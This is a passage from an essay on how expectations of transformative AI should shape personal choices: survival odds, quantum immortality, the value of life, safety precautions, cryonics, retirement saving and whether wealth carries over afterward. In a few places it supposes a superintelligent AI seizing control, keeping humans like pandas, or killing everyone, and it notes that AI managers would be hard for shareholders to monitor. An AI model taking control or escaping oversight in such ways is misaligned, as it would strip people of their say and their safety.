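For the self-regarding revolutionary who moves from plan A to plan B, this is −0.02 × 100 + 0.18 × 10 = −0.2, the difference between 20 and 19.8. The essay's example is a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0% but make the future 5% less valuable by locking in authoritarian control. If the future is worth 100 without the world government, the lower risk gains 1 and the worse future loses 5. The essay uses this case against Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, which would recommend the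 world government even though it is the worse option. The rule would be right if every future were either nearly worthless or about equally good, just as someone whose V is fixed should try only to stay alive.

An agent can't use a forecast of civilisation's survival, S, as her own chance of survival, s, because either can survive without the other. She could die of a heart attack in a century when civilisation comes through safely. She could also live on when civilisation doesn't survive. *Beyond Existential Risk* mentions a superintelligent AI that takes control and creates an almost worthless future but keeps some humans alive, as people have done with giant pandas. If she were one of those humans, she would have survived, though by MacAskill's definition civilisation would not.

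### Planning only for worlds in which one survives

Some people go further than cancelling s and ignore every outcome in which they die. The online post *Rational retirement plans* argues that people in their twenties to forties should not save money to spend more than twenty years from now, because superintelligence will probably have arrived by then and will either kill everyone or make money nearly worthless. One commenter objected that even if AI kills everyone in 99% of worlds, a person will experience only the other 1%, and in many of those she will want retirement savings.

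The commenter believes in the *many-worlds interpretation* of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum measurement happens, each in a separate branch of reality. But part of his conclusion doesn't depend on that interpretation. Suppose a woman has already set aside her retirement money and is choosing between two funds that pay out only after the event. Her chance of survival, s, is 1% whichever fund she chooses, so it cancels when she compares them. She should choose the fund that would serve her better if she lives, so ignoring the worlds in which she dies gives the right answer in this case.

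Considering only the futures in which she survives gives the wrong answer when she is deciding whether to save at all. Suppose saving would reduce her enjoyment now by 3 units and add 50 to V. If she considers only survival, she will save, because 50 is more than 3. But she loses the 3 units in every future, including those in which she later dies, and gains the 50 only if she survives. With a 1% chance of survival, the expected gain is only 0.5, so she should spend the money.

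Following the argument does more harm when a choice affects s. Papineau (2003), in *Why You Don't Want to Get in the Box with Schrödinger's Cat*, discusses an example from the philosopher Peter J. Lewis. Someone invites you to spend an hour in a box that has a 50% chance of filling with deadly fumes, depending on whether a radioactive atom decays. If you refuse, you face a significant chance of a bad but not life-threatening punishment. Suppose your life is worth 100 and refusing brings a 50% chance of a punishment that reduces this value by 10. Refusing is then worth 95 and getting in is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. If you leave out the branch in which you die, getting in seems to be worth 100, so you should get in. Peter Lewis argued that an interpretation closely related to many-worlds has this implication.

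The philosopher David Lewis reached a similar view in *How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?*, a 2001 lecture published in 2004. He held that nobody should expect to any degree to experience being dead, because "there is no such experience" (quoted in *Expecting Immortality*, 2007). Someone about to split into a living branch and a dead one should therefore be confident of surviving. According to the University of Manchester's *David Lewis and Science Fiction*, he had believed this since about 1960, when he read a story about a company that claimed to transport its customers but actually copied them and killed the originals. He didn't think this was very wicked if the killing was painless, and he thought it would be a better way to get to Melbourne than a 17-hour flight.

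Lewis is right that nobody will experience being dead, but a person can still expect her experience to end. *Expecting Immortality* suggests that if one branch of a person sees a bullet coming and then dies, she should give that branch its share of her expectations, as a future in which she sees the bullet and then experiences nothing more.

Papineau gives two reasons to include death in the calculation even though the agent won't experience being dead. First, expected utility depends on comparisons, so if survival is valuable because of the experiences it brings, an outcome without them is worse, even if nobody is there to experience it. Second, a person can reasonably care about things she will never experience, such as whether her secret garden flourishes after her death. He also points out that if outcomes without experience didn't count, everyone could ignore the risk of death, whether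 quantum mechanics implies many worlds or only one.

He also rejects the idea that the person should put her chance of survival at 100%. Whoever climbs out of the box after the hour can be certain of having survived, but she has to decide before getting in, when her chance is 50%. The emigrant who plans as though he will arrive doesn't make this mistake, because he assumes arrival only to compare options that don't affect his chance of arriving.

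O'Brien (2025), in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, defends the view that Papineau rejects. He says that a person who asks what to expect may mean either what will happen or which future she will find herself in. Branches without her have no bearing on the second question, so she discards them rather than giving them a utility of zero. Discarding them raises the value of the box from 50 to 100. He applies this only to value that comes from her own experience, so she can still care about her grieving family. He thinks that no objective fact shows this attitude to be irrational, and that the disagreement is about what people care about.

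Leaving death out of the calculation is very odd for an expected utility maximiser, because she then chooses exactly as though dying were as good as surviving. In the first box, death would have to be worth 100. If a second box left its survivors with a life worth only 50, death there would have to be worth 50. No single utility for death fits both choices, so she is not maximising expected utility over outcomes that include her death. O'Brien would answer that, for her own experience, death was never one of the outcomes. But this answer requires another branch in which she lives, and in a single world with a 50% chance of death, she may have no future to experience.

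The existence of such branches is disputed. Adlam and Barandes (2026) argue in *Against Many Worlds* that the many-worlds interpretation cannot account for the probabilities on which quantum theory's predictions depend. Even if they are wrong, a 99% chance of dying from AI needn't mean death in 99% of branches. In *Quantum Immortality*, Miller and Turchin separate the chance that pessimists about AI are mistaken from the chance that they are right and humanity gets extremely lucky. In their example, quantum events affect only whether humanity gets lucky. If the 1% chance of survival is mostly the chance that the pessimists are mistaken, and they turn out to be right, there may be very few branches in which anyone survives to need a pension.

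Miller and Turchin also show that being certain of surviving has strange consequences. A woman guesses the tenth digit of π without knowing it, then goes to sleep. During the night someone tosses seven coins and kills her unless her guess was right or all seven land heads. Her chance of waking is about 10.7%, and if she wakes, there is a 93% chance that her guess was right. But if she is certain tonight that she will wake, it seems to follow that her guess is already 93% likely to be right, even though she picked one of ten digits. Miller and Turchin treat this as a serious paradox and consider giving up on such probabilities, or accepting that present events can somehow reflect future survival. The paradox doesn't arise if she treats the 93% as conditional on waking, because tonight her guess is still only 10% likely to be right.

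The view would not make deadly risks attractive in most real cases either. O'Brien limits his argument to ideal cases in which death comes with no delay, but a car or a failing heart can leave a person alive and badly hurt. Suppose a man considers running across a motorway for a prize that would raise the value of his life from 100 to 110. In 90% of branches he dies, in 9% he survives with injuries that leave his life worth 20, and in 1% he gets the prize unhurt. If he ignores the branches in which he dies, he is injured in 90% of those that remain and gets the prize in 10%. Running is then worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 110 = 29, compared with 100 for staying where he is, so he should stay. *Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty* (2019) recounts David Lewis's bleaker warning that someone who always survives in some branch would end up crippled, lonely and deathly ill without ever dying.

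## How much is it worth to stay alive until the event?

The 40-year-old woman can drive less, see her doctor more often and take up swimming. To judge whether these precautions are worth the trouble and expense, she needs to know how much they raise s and how much that increase is worth to her.

### Which comes first?

Suppose the event has a constant hazard rate λ (the Greek letter lambda) and the woman has a constant hazard rate of death m. If λ is 10% a year and m is 1%, then in any given week the event is ten times as likely to come as her death, so it has ten chances in eleven of coming first. In general, the chance r that she lives to see the event is

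r = λ / (λ + m)

We can also get this by adding up over time. The chance that neither has happened by time t is e^(−(λ+m)t), and the event then arrives at the rate λ, so r is the integral of λe^(−(λ+m)t) over all t from zero onwards, which is λ/(λ + m). Putting this into the earlier formula s = r × (1 − c), where c is the chance that the event kills her, gives

s = λ / (λ + m) × (1 − c)

Suppose she halves her annual risk of death, m, from 1% to 0.5% by being more careful. If the event's annual rate, λ, is 10%, her chance of living to see it, r, rises from 91% to 95%. If λ is 2%, r rises from 67% to 80%. Caution raises her chances more at the lower rate because the average wait is 50 years instead of 10, which gives her more time to die before the event.

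The gain doesn't keep growing as the event gets further away. When λ = 0.1%, which means an average wait of a thousand years, halving m raises r only from 9% to 17%, because she will probably die before the event however careful she is.

She also has to be careful for longer when the event is further off. If V is 1,000, c is zero and we ignore whatever she enjoys before the event, halving m adds 43 units when λ is 10% and 133 units when λ is 2%. But she has to keep up her habits for an average of 9.5 years when λ is 10% and 40 years when it is 2%, so each year of caution gains her about 4.5 units when the event is near and 3.3 when it is far away. Both figures equal the cut in her yearly risk of death, 0.005, multiplied by s × V before the cut. A precaution that is equally burdensome every year is therefore slightly more worthwhile when the event is close, even though it gains her less in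 total.

Gustafsson and Kosonen use a death rate of 0.13% for people of about 30. At that rate, and with λ at 5%, r is 97.5%, and halving the death rate raises it to 98.7%. A young person gains little from the halving because she will very probably see the event anyway. But the formula assumes a constant death rate, and real death rates rise with age, so if the wait is long it overstates her chance of seeing the event.

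### When the event itself is dangerous

Personal caution is less valuable when c is high, because the event will probably kill her even if caution keeps her alive until then. With λ at 2%, halving m adds 13 percentage points to s if the event is harmless, but only about one point if c is 0.9.

She still has the years before the event to protect, but there may be few of them. Someone certain that the event will kill everyone in about ten years has less reason to quit smoking than someone who has never heard of it.

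Health economists study the same problem under the name "competing risks". *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* (Dow, Philipson and colleagues, 1997) argues that because nobody can die twice, people will not waste resources on preventing any cause of death except the most immediate. Removing one danger can therefore make it more worthwhile to guard against the others. *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* (Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin, 1999) concludes that judging a vaccination programme only by its effect on the target disease may seriously underestimate its value. In the formula for s, lowering c from 0.9 to 0.2 makes the gain from halving m eight times as large.

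In practice, the two can also compete. Chang, who extended this theory, looked for the conditions under which precautions against different risks reinforce each other, and found that some precautions may become substitutes if those conditions fail. For example, if the woman gives money to research on making the event safer, she can't spend that money on her health checks.

### The value of a statistical life

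To compare a health check with a holiday, she needs a price for survival. Economists usually start from *willingness to pay*, the most a person would give up for a small cut in her risk of death. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, describe a guardrail that reduces the risk of death by one in a million for each of a million passers-by, and so saves one life on average. If each would pay $10 for it, together they would pay $10 million, which is the *value of a statistical life*. This value applies to tiny risks, and nobody would accept certain death for the same amount.

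Many of the estimates come from comparing pay in dangerous and safe jobs and treating the difference as the money workers accept for the extra risk. *Risk without reward* (2023) quotes critics who call this method highly unreliable and find it striking that danger is the only job feature for which a literature claims to find such compensation. A commenter on *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026) replies that there is good evidence of compensation for many job features, including risk. The usual figure of about $10 million could therefore be substantially wrong, though people who expect a transformative event argue over differences of a factor of a thousand.

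### Why a lower chance of survival raises the price

Take an agent with no heirs, whose wealth w is useful to her only if she survives. Her expected utility is s × u(w), where u(w) now stands for the utility of being alive with wealth w. A small rise in s, written ds, gains her u(w) × ds. Paying a small sum dw costs her s × u′(w) × dw, where u′(w) is the utility of one more dollar if she lives. At the most she should pay, these are equal, so her willingness to pay per unit of survival is

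dw/ds = u(w) / (s × u′(w))

Since s is in the denominator, the price rises as her chance of survival falls. Suppose she has $500,000 and her utility is the square root of her wealth. She should pay up to about $10,000 to raise s from 99% to 100%, $19,000 to raise it from 50% to 51%, and $87,000 to raise it from 10% to 11%.

A person will pay more for an extra percentage point of survival when she is more likely to die, which Pratt and Zeckhauser call the *dead-anyway effect*. The extra point adds the same expected utility whatever her survival probability s, but a dollar is worth less to her if she will probably die before she can spend it. A person with a fatal disease may therefore rationally spend nearly everything she has on a small chance of a cure.

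Most people feel, as Pratt and Zeckhauser note, that in Russian roulette, removing the only bullet from a six-chamber gun is worth more than removing one of four. On the square-root function, however, the player should be willing to give up as much as 56% of his wealth to go from four bullets to three, but only 31% to remove the only bullet.

Pratt and Zeckhauser describe a limit to this, which they call the *high-payment effect*. As someone pays more, she grows poorer, and each further dollar hurts more. A community beside a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to remove one-tenth of an expected death, but a typical person facing that entire risk alone would hardly pay so much. In their calculations, the dead-anyway effect is stronger relative to the high-payment effect when the cut in risk is small and the initial risk is high.

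For the woman of 40, the effect applies only to money she is saving for after the event. Money she would otherwise spend on next summer's holiday keeps nearly all its value, because she will almost certainly be alive to enjoy it.

What she should pay also depends on which risk is high. Suppose c rises from zero to 0.5. A precaution against heart disease then adds half as much to s, but each point of s is worth twice as many dollars, because her savings are also half as likely to be of use. If she has no heirs, the two changes cancel, and c doesn't affect what she should pay out of those savings. It does lower how much of this year's pleasures she should give up. When people care about what they leave behind, Eeckhoudt and Hammitt's *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life* (2001) finds that a risk the precaution doesn't touch lowers willingness to pay under reasonable assumptions.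 The reduction can be substantial if that other risk is large, as a c of 0.5 is, and is negligible if it is small.

### Heirs and insurance

The formula assumes that money has no value to a person after death and that nobody can buy insurance. *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Breyer and Felder, 2005) drops both assumptions.

A person with no heirs can buy an annuity, a contract that pays out only if she lives. If 100 people each put $100,000 into a pool for whoever is alive in twenty years, and half of them survive, each survivor gets $200,000 and none of the money goes to those who died. Breyer and Felder show that willingness to pay for survival still rises with the risk of death, but for a different reason. When fewer people survive, each survivor is richer, so a dollar matters less to her and she would give up more money to survive.

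Heirs can reverse the result. Consider a mother who supports her daughter from her wages and has little saved. If she dies, the wages stop, and a dollar of savings matters more to the daughter than it would have to both of them if the mother had lived. The more likely the mother is to die, the more valuable her savings become, and the less she should pay for a small increase in her chance of survival. Life insurance doesn't necessarily restore the original result, because a higher risk of death makes the cover more expensive and leaves her with less money.

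The evidence on how people behave is inconclusive. Breyer and Felder cite a 1987 questionnaire study in which most groups offered to pay more for a cut in risk when the initial risk was smaller, and a later panel study which found that risk had no significant effect on how much people value money. So the woman should not assume that a poor chance of reaching the event justifies heavy spending on survival. Such spending may be justified if she lives alone with large savings, but probably isn't if her family depends on her salary.

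### Is a life worth ten billion dollars?

All of this takes V as given. Adam Zerner tried to put a figure on it in *How much should we value life?*, and concluded that people who expect superintelligence should value their lives about a thousand times more highly than usual. He multiplied four numbers:

1. *The chance of living to see superintelligence.* His estimate of 70% for a 30-year-old became 90% once he supposed that medical progress would raise life expectancy to 150.
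2. *The chance that it goes well.* In a survey of AI experts by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, the average respondent put 52% on a good outcome and 31% on a bad one. Zerner left out the neutral outcomes and rounded the result to 60%.
3. *The length of life afterwards.* He considered everything from 100 years to infinity, and settled on 100,000 as a cautious figure.
4. *The value of each of those years.* He chose $500,000, compared with the usual $200,000 for a year of life now, though he suspected the true figure was far higher.

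The first two gave a 54% chance of a good life after the event, or 54,000 expected years, worth $27 billion. Zerner then allowed a 30% chance of dying earlier in something like a nuclear war and lowered the chance of a good outcome to 40%. That left 60% × 40% × 100,000 = 24,000 years, worth $12 billion. Deliberately pessimistic inputs (10%, 10%, 10,000 years and $1 million a year) still came to $100 million, ten times the usual value of a life. The 10,000 expected years in his opening example were a simpler illustration.

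Zerner counts a bad outcome as adding no years because he assumes that nobody would have to go on living in it. Commenters discussed whether that would always be true, and one thought it very likely, since an AI would have to be aimed at human misery almost as precisely as a good one must be aimed at human welfare.

Zerner rounded his result to $10 billion and applied it to Covid, driving and *cryonics*, the freezing of a body after death in the hope that later technology can revive it. He assumed that a healthy, vaccinated 30-year-old in 2021 had a 0.004% chance of dying if infected with Covid. On that basis, he put the risk of eating indoors in his area at $400 each time, so he thought he should avoid it. American roads see about one death per 100 million miles driven, and he put the cost of driving at $10 a mile, or $2.50 for a careful driver, which he found just about tolerable. But he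 understated the cost tenfold, because $10 billion divided by 100 million is $100. On his premises, even a careful driver pays $25 a mile.

He judged cryonics well worth paying for. He guessed that it had a 30% chance of working, which also lowers the value of avoiding an early death from $12 billion to $8.4 billion.

### How much depends on the lifespan?

A commenter objected that there was little point in refining the other numbers when the lifespan alone could vary by a factor of ten billion. Assuming a life of 100 trillion years, which is physically possible, could justify almost any precaution. With Zerner's other inputs unchanged, driving a mile would then cost the average driver $120 billion.

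The same commenter pointed out that Zerner had left out pure time preference. If someone discounts at a constant yearly rate d, an endless series of equally good years is worth only 1/d years today. At 1% a year, 100,000 years and 100 trillion years both count as 100. Before any discount for the wait until the event, Zerner's $12 billion becomes 24% × 100 × $500,000 = $12 million, which is close to the usual figure. At 0.1% it becomes $120 million.

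Zerner conceded that this might be the crux. He accepted that people do discount the future, but saw no reason why they should, because his self in 100,000 years would be just as conscious and real as his present one. The commenter replied that people can't decide to stop discounting, just as they can't decide to care about strangers as much as themselves. Zerner compared people who discount to a teenager who ignores his own future, but the commenter saw nothing wrong with being that teenager. By the end Zerner leaned towards discounting a little, but they didn't agree on how much.

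Expected utility theory takes an agent's preferences as given, so it can't settle this for them. But the objection succeeds against the $10 billion figure. An agent who accepts all of Zerner's probabilities can still arrive at an ordinary value of life by caring 1% less about each year than the one before. Diminishing marginal utility has a similar effect. On the bounded function used earlier, 40 more years are worth 40 and no life is worth more than 100. A 24% chance of 100,000 years instead of 40 then raises the expected utility of staying alive only from 40 to about 54.

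Another commenter thought that Zerner had overlooked wealth. A person who would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying wouldn't pay the same to avoid a 0.01% chance just because her life expectancy had risen a hundredfold, since she would soon be bankrupt. Zerner answered that the vast value of life after the event outweighs this. That value can justify a painful expense, but she still can't spend more than she has. If she values her life at $10 billion, avoiding a 0.01% risk is worth $1 million to her, which she can't pay if she has only $500,000. She would have to rank precautions by their cost per unit of risk avoided, buy the cheapest first, and stop when the next one would mean giving up too much else in her life.

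### Which precautions pass?

A middle case helps show which precautions are worthwhile. It combines Zerner's 24% chance of a good life after the event with Bostrom's life expectancy of 1,400 years and the usual $200,000 a year, with no time preference. Staying alive is then worth about $70 million. The table compares the cost of the risk from 10,000 miles of average driving and from one indoor meal in 2021.

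| Value of staying alive | A year's driving | One indoor meal |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (usual) | $1,000 | $0.40 |
| $70 million (middle case) | $7,000 | $2.80 |
| $10 billion (Zerner) | $1,000,000 | $400 |

Wearing a seat belt, not smoking and treating high blood pressure take little money or effort for the risk they remove. They are worthwhile if a life is valued at $10 million, so neglecting them is a mistake regardless of any theory about superintelligence.

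The event matters more for expensive precautions. A safer car that halved an average driver's risk of dying in a crash would be worth $500 a year at the usual value and $3,500 in the middle case, so a person who expects a long life after the event might buy one even if a neighbour without that expectation should not. She might also take the train for long journeys, or pay for a health check that her doctor considers optional. If she discounts later years at 1% a year, most of her reasons for these extra precautions disappear.

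It takes much more extreme assumptions to justify giving up restaurants or never getting into a car. For anyone whose work and friends are a drive away, the loss from avoiding cars could easily exceed $7,000 a year. Zerner could reply that even a one in a thousand chance of living 10 billion years is worth 10 million years in expectation. But then her decision to stay at home depends almost entirely on the number for which she has the least evidence, and she faces the problem of tiny probabilities and enormous payoffs described earlier.

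The value of cryonics depends more on the chance of revival than on how long the later life lasts. If she has a 10% chance of dying of ordinary causes before the event, the event has a 40% chance of going well, and revival has Zerner's 30% chance of working, then signing up gives her a 1.2% chance of the later life. With a 1% discount rate, that life is worth at most $20 million, so signing up is worth up to $240,000. If the chance of revival is only 1%, signing up is worth at most $8,000. Zerner based the 30% on supporters' opinions and on the clever people who had signed up, and he noted that few of the scientists who endorsed the idea were neuroscientists. The decision also depends on who else needs the money. A woman with no heirs who can pay from her estate gives up almost nothing, so she could reasonably sign up at a lower chance of revival than a mother with a young daughter should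 accept.

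## Do savings and influence carry over to the other side?

The woman of 40 also has to decide how much money to save for life after the event. She knows roughly how much pleasure she gives up by saving a dollar, but the dollar's later value to her depends on which future arrives and whether anyone still respects her claim to it.

### When should she save another dollar?

Four futures matter. The event may not have come by the time she needs the money. It may bring abundance, which makes her rich whether she saved or not. It may bring displacement, in which machines do her job, her wages stop and other people receive most of the gains. Or it may bring a catastrophe that kills her.

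She should save one more dollar if

Σ qᵢ × Rᵢ × u′(xᵢ) > u′(x₀)

The right-hand side is what one more dollar is worth to her now, when she spends x₀. The left-hand side adds up what that dollar, if saved, would be worth in each future i. As in the holiday example, the comparison is only about the next dollar. The probability that future i comes about and she is alive in it is qᵢ, and xᵢ is what she will have to spend there. Rᵢ is the *gross return*, the number of dollars at today's prices that each saved dollar becomes, so a gross return of 1.6 is a gain of 60%. Catastrophe adds nothing to the sum.

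Suppose her utility is again the natural logarithm of what she spends, so that one more unit is worth 1/x to her. She spends 50 now (in thousands of dollars a year) and would have 40 in retirement if the event hasn't come. It has a 0.5 chance of coming first, and she has a 0.8 chance of surviving it if it does. We can leave other causes of death aside. Saving another unit costs her 1/50 = 0.02. If the event would bring her 5,000, the saved unit is worth

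R × (0.5/40 + 0.5 × 0.8/5,000) = 0.01258 × R

This is more than 0.02 only if R is above about 1.6. If the event would leave her with 20, the saved unit is worth

R × (0.5/40 + 0.5 × 0.8/20) = 0.0325 × R

and she should save even at zero interest. She should save even if she expected to lose a third of the money.

If she expected no event, she would save at any gross return above 0.8, because she expects to be poorer in retirement than she is now. An even chance of the event, with abundance if it comes, doubles that threshold to 1.6. Over twenty years, that requires a return of only about 2.3% a year after inflation, so a good chance of abundance doesn't by itself make saving foolish. If she can't tell whether the event would bring her 5,000 or 20, she should save even at zero interest as long as she thinks the bad case has at least a 37% chance, given that she survives. At a gross return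 of 1.3, a 14% chance is enough.

Abundance weakens the case for saving only if she would have it without saving. If the 5,000 is a payment that everyone receives, another saved unit adds very little to it. But if it comes from 5 units of shares that grew a thousandfold, one more unit of shares would have brought her another 1,000. That is worth 0.4 × 1,000/5,000 = 0.08, which is four times what the unit is worth to her now.

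Logarithmic utility may be a poor measure of what money is worth to a very rich person after the event. If she could use it to buy extra centuries of life or a better memory, the next dollar might be worth far more than 1/5,000. But most goods may become so cheap that she can buy everything she wants and lacks only the time to enjoy it, as billionaires already do. The calculation also depends on her still wanting what money buys.

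### Retirement

One rule of thumb for people who expect transformative AI is to multiply the amount they would otherwise save by the chance that it won't arrive before they retire. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that it won't arrive by then would save 40% of the normal amount. The rule assumes that savings will be useless if transformative AI does arrive, on much the same grounds as the post *Rational retirement plans*.

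Even on that assumption, the rule gives a savings rate that is slightly too low, because it ignores diminishing marginal utility. Suppose the woman would normally save a sixth of her income, which is the best split under logarithmic utility if retirement counts a fifth as much as the present. With an even chance of the event, retirement counts only a tenth as much, so she should save one-eleventh of her income, but the rule gives one-twelfth. The gap is larger for someone who would normally save half, who should save a third when the rule gives a quarter.

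The assumption itself is the bigger problem. If she has a 0.8 chance of surviving the event, and 30% of the futures in which she survives leave her with nothing but her savings, she should save 11% of her income. That is about two-thirds of the normal amount, whereas under the rule she would save half the normal amount. People who expect AI to take their jobs soon have reason to save more than they would under the rule, and so do people whose employers match their contributions. If her employer adds a dollar for each dollar she pays in, her gross return is 2 before any growth, which is above the threshold of 1.6. Early withdrawals from American retirement accounts commonly incur a 10% penalty, but she would still keep 1.8 before tax if her plan let her take the money out.

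Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, went much further on a podcast in January 2026. "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years," he said, because it wouldn't matter. *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he expects AI to surpass the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030, and AI and robots to produce enough for everyone to have whatever they want. He admitted to being more optimistic than most people, and warned of social unrest and a loss of meaning when nobody's job matters. HousingWire quotes a longer version, in which he said saving will be irrelevant *if* any of his predictions are true.

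Musk's advice is good only for someone who is nearly certain of the future he describes, which is the one in which saving is least useful. At 5% a year after inflation, a dollar grows to 2.65 dollars in twenty years. If the woman thinks that only abundance or no event is possible, she should save another dollar at that return unless she is more than 70% sure of abundance. Even if she were 90% sure, she should provide herself with about 14 a year in case there is no event, because living on almost nothing in old age would be much worse than living on slightly less now.

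In RNZ's *Should you take Elon Musk's advice not to save for retirement?* (2026), Dean Anderson, the founder of the investment firm Kernel Wealth, called Musk's advice poor and a major risk for most people. Anderson's firm makes money from people who save, but the figures support his view. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which fewer than half of American adults said they could cover a $2,000 expense from their savings. For most of them, the next dollar saved protects against something like a car breakdown next month, and superintelligence has little bearing on that need.

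In July 2026, Musk told *The Economist* that money would be irrelevant by 2036. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla replied that this would be true "only if the politics permits this great abundance", according to *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Khosla thinks AI could support a comfortable life for everyone or enrich a small elite while everyone else becomes less secure, depending on what governments do. He accepts that the machines will produce enough for abundance but doesn't rule out what this report calls displacement. Musk's argument is about production, so a saver can't use it to estimate how likely displacement is. Lichtenberg notes that both men have large financial stakes in AI.

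A better defence of not saving is that the decision is reversible. In the 1940s and 1950s, some researchers at RAND, an American defence think tank, reportedly stopped saving for retirement because they expected a nuclear war. When the war didn't come, they could start again. The woman of 40 could likewise stop now and reconsider at 50, when she will know much more about where AI is going. If the event hasn't come by then, and her savings earn 5% a year, she would have to save about twice as much each year to have the same sum at 70, which is expensive but possible on a good salary. However, the RAND researchers' skills stayed in demand. If she loses her job to AI at 48, she won't have the wages to make up for the missing years.

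### Saving to get a share of the machines' wages

Up to now, it has made no difference to the woman how much her neighbours save. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, considers what happens if it does. In Maresca's model, transformative AI takes over all human work on the day it arrives. The total amount of labour stays the same, but the wages now go to whoever controls the AI that does it. Each household gets an allotment of AI labour for good, and its size depends on how rich the household is on that day. The allotment is proportional to

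(k/K)^θ

where k is the household's wealth and K is the average. (Maresca writes the exponent as λ, which already stands for the event's hazard rate here.) If θ is 0, every household gets the same amount. If θ is 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more. With a higher θ, the richest get nearly everything.

Suppose 1,000 families have $100,000 each, and AI labour will earn $50 million a year. If θ is 1, each family can expect $50,000 a year. A family that saves another $10,000 while the others do nothing can expect almost $55,000. But every family has the same reason to save more, and if they all do, each still gets $50,000 and has given up $10,000 of spending. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by competing, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if none had competed.

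The competition adds a term to the value of saving one more unit:

p × (θ/k) × W

Here p is the chance that AI arrives in the next year, k is the household's wealth, and W is the utility of all later income from an average allotment, valued from today. The term, which Maresca calls the strategic premium, is zero if θ is zero and grows as p rises.

He works out what this would do to interest rates, using dates for AI's arrival from forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI timelines, and from the forecasting site Metaculus. In his model, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% a year to 30% when AI arrives. The table gives interest rates in the model's first year.

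| Forecast and length of loan | Equal allotments (θ = 0) | In proportion to wealth (θ = 1) | Strongly favouring the rich (θ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 1 year | 3.05% | 9.85% | 10.87% |
| Cotra, 30 years | 7.21% | 12.22% | 13.29% |
| Metaculus, 1 year | 3.07% | 16.34% | 18.51% |
| Metaculus, 30 years | 5.66% | 12.47% | 15.44% |

Interest rates rise because only capital, such as a stake in a factory, counts towards a household's allotment. Money lent to somebody else doesn't count, so lenders want higher interest for giving up a chance at a larger allotment. Meanwhile, the extra saving makes capital plentiful and lowers what it earns in production.

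The model's households begin by saving about 80% of what the economy produces, a rate Maresca calls extreme. When θ is 0, they expect to be rich, so for the first 5 to 12 years they instead spend more than the economy produces and run down their capital. The same belief about when AI will arrive can therefore lead to heavy saving or to none, depending on how people expect the gains to be divided.

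Maresca assumes the value of θ rather than estimating it. He thinks it could well be 1 or more, because the richest may be best placed to take control of AI. His model has no catastrophe, and all its households have the same wealth and share the views of people who follow AI closely. Most real households don't share those views, so greater confidence among forecasters isn't enough reason to expect interest rates of 16%. Real wealth is also very unequal. If θ were 4, a family with half the average wealth would get one-sixteenth as much AI labour as a family with average wealth, and might do better to campaign for a lower θ than to save.

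Instead of saving more, a person could buy assets that pay most if AI takes their job. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) describes shares in AI companies as a partial hedge of this kind. In the paper's main example, AI raises total consumption by half but cuts the typical household's consumption by a quarter. The dividends of AI companies rise by a factor of 3.2, and those of other companies by a factor of only 1.2. The hedge is imperfect because much of AI is privately held and because demand from other investors raises the price of the shares. According to the paper, a 1% yearly chance of such an event could roughly double the price of AI shares relative to their dividends. At that price, a dollar in AI shares brings 1.6 units of income after the event, compared with 1.2 from a dollar in ordinary shares, but only half as much as ordinary shares if the event never happens. A risk of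 extinction lowers the premium, because shares are worthless to investors if everyone dies. An AI system generated all of the paper except the preface, in which Chen warns that one proposition, about when households would rather block AI development, is incorrect as written. The general idea of a hedge doesn't depend on that proposition, but the exact figures deserve some caution.

### Will anyone honour the claims?

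Shares are useful after the event only if whoever then holds power respects them. In the example where the event leaves the woman with 20, she should save at zero interest only if she thinks there is at least a 37.5% chance that her savings will still be hers afterwards.

Some people argue that wealth will matter more than ever after transformative AI arrives. Today it is hard to buy talent, because gifted people are rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to work for just anyone. After that, anyone with enough money could hire as many copies of a brilliant AI as they liked. People without capital would lose their wages, along with the power to strike or to start a rival firm. Governments would also have less practical reason to educate and please their citizens, because they would need skilled workers less. If history is a guide, redistribution is unlikely to come by choice, because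 the great reductions in inequality followed wars, revolutions, plagues and the collapse of states.

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander summarises the argument that if everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone's savings will grow at the same rate, so the ranking of rich and poor on the day of the event will stay fixed for ever. He thinks this outcome less likely. Inequality could even grow. The economist Philip Trammell recounts Thomas Piketty's evidence that large fortunes earn higher returns than small ones, partly because they can pay for better managers and reach more kinds of investment. Good AI advice for everyone might remove the first advantage but not the second.

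A permanent order of this kind depends on conditions that forecasts of it often leave unstated, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Dos Capital*. Humans have to survive, remain the main owners of capital, and keep investing sensibly in a world of minds far better than theirs. Others have to respect private property indefinitely, however much of it one person owns. These conditions are a serious problem for a plan to own a galaxy in a million years, but much less of one for a plan to live on savings for five years after losing a job, which needs property rights to last only that long.

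Another objection is that savers may keep their claims but own a shrinking share of total wealth. Before the Industrial Revolution, the landed aristocracy owned most of the capital in Europe and controlled its politics. In many countries they lost that position without having their land confiscated, because the new wealth came from factories and railways, often built by people who began with a small loan and reinvested their profits. A saver today can buy a fund that holds the largest listed companies, but she can't easily buy a share of every new firm, and the fastest growth may be in firms that AI systems start and run. If existing owners capture 99% of the new wealth in each round of growth, their share of the total halves in about 70 rounds, and if they capture half, it falls below 0.1% in ten rounds.

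How well her savings carry over may depend on what she wants them for. If the economy grows a thousandfold while her share of it falls to a tenth of what it was, she is a hundred times richer. That is a very good result if she is saving to live well, but if she is saving to have a say in how the future goes, she has lost nine-tenths of her influence. She may lose more, because shareholders already find it hard to control managers who know the business better than they do, and AI managers would be much harder to monitor.

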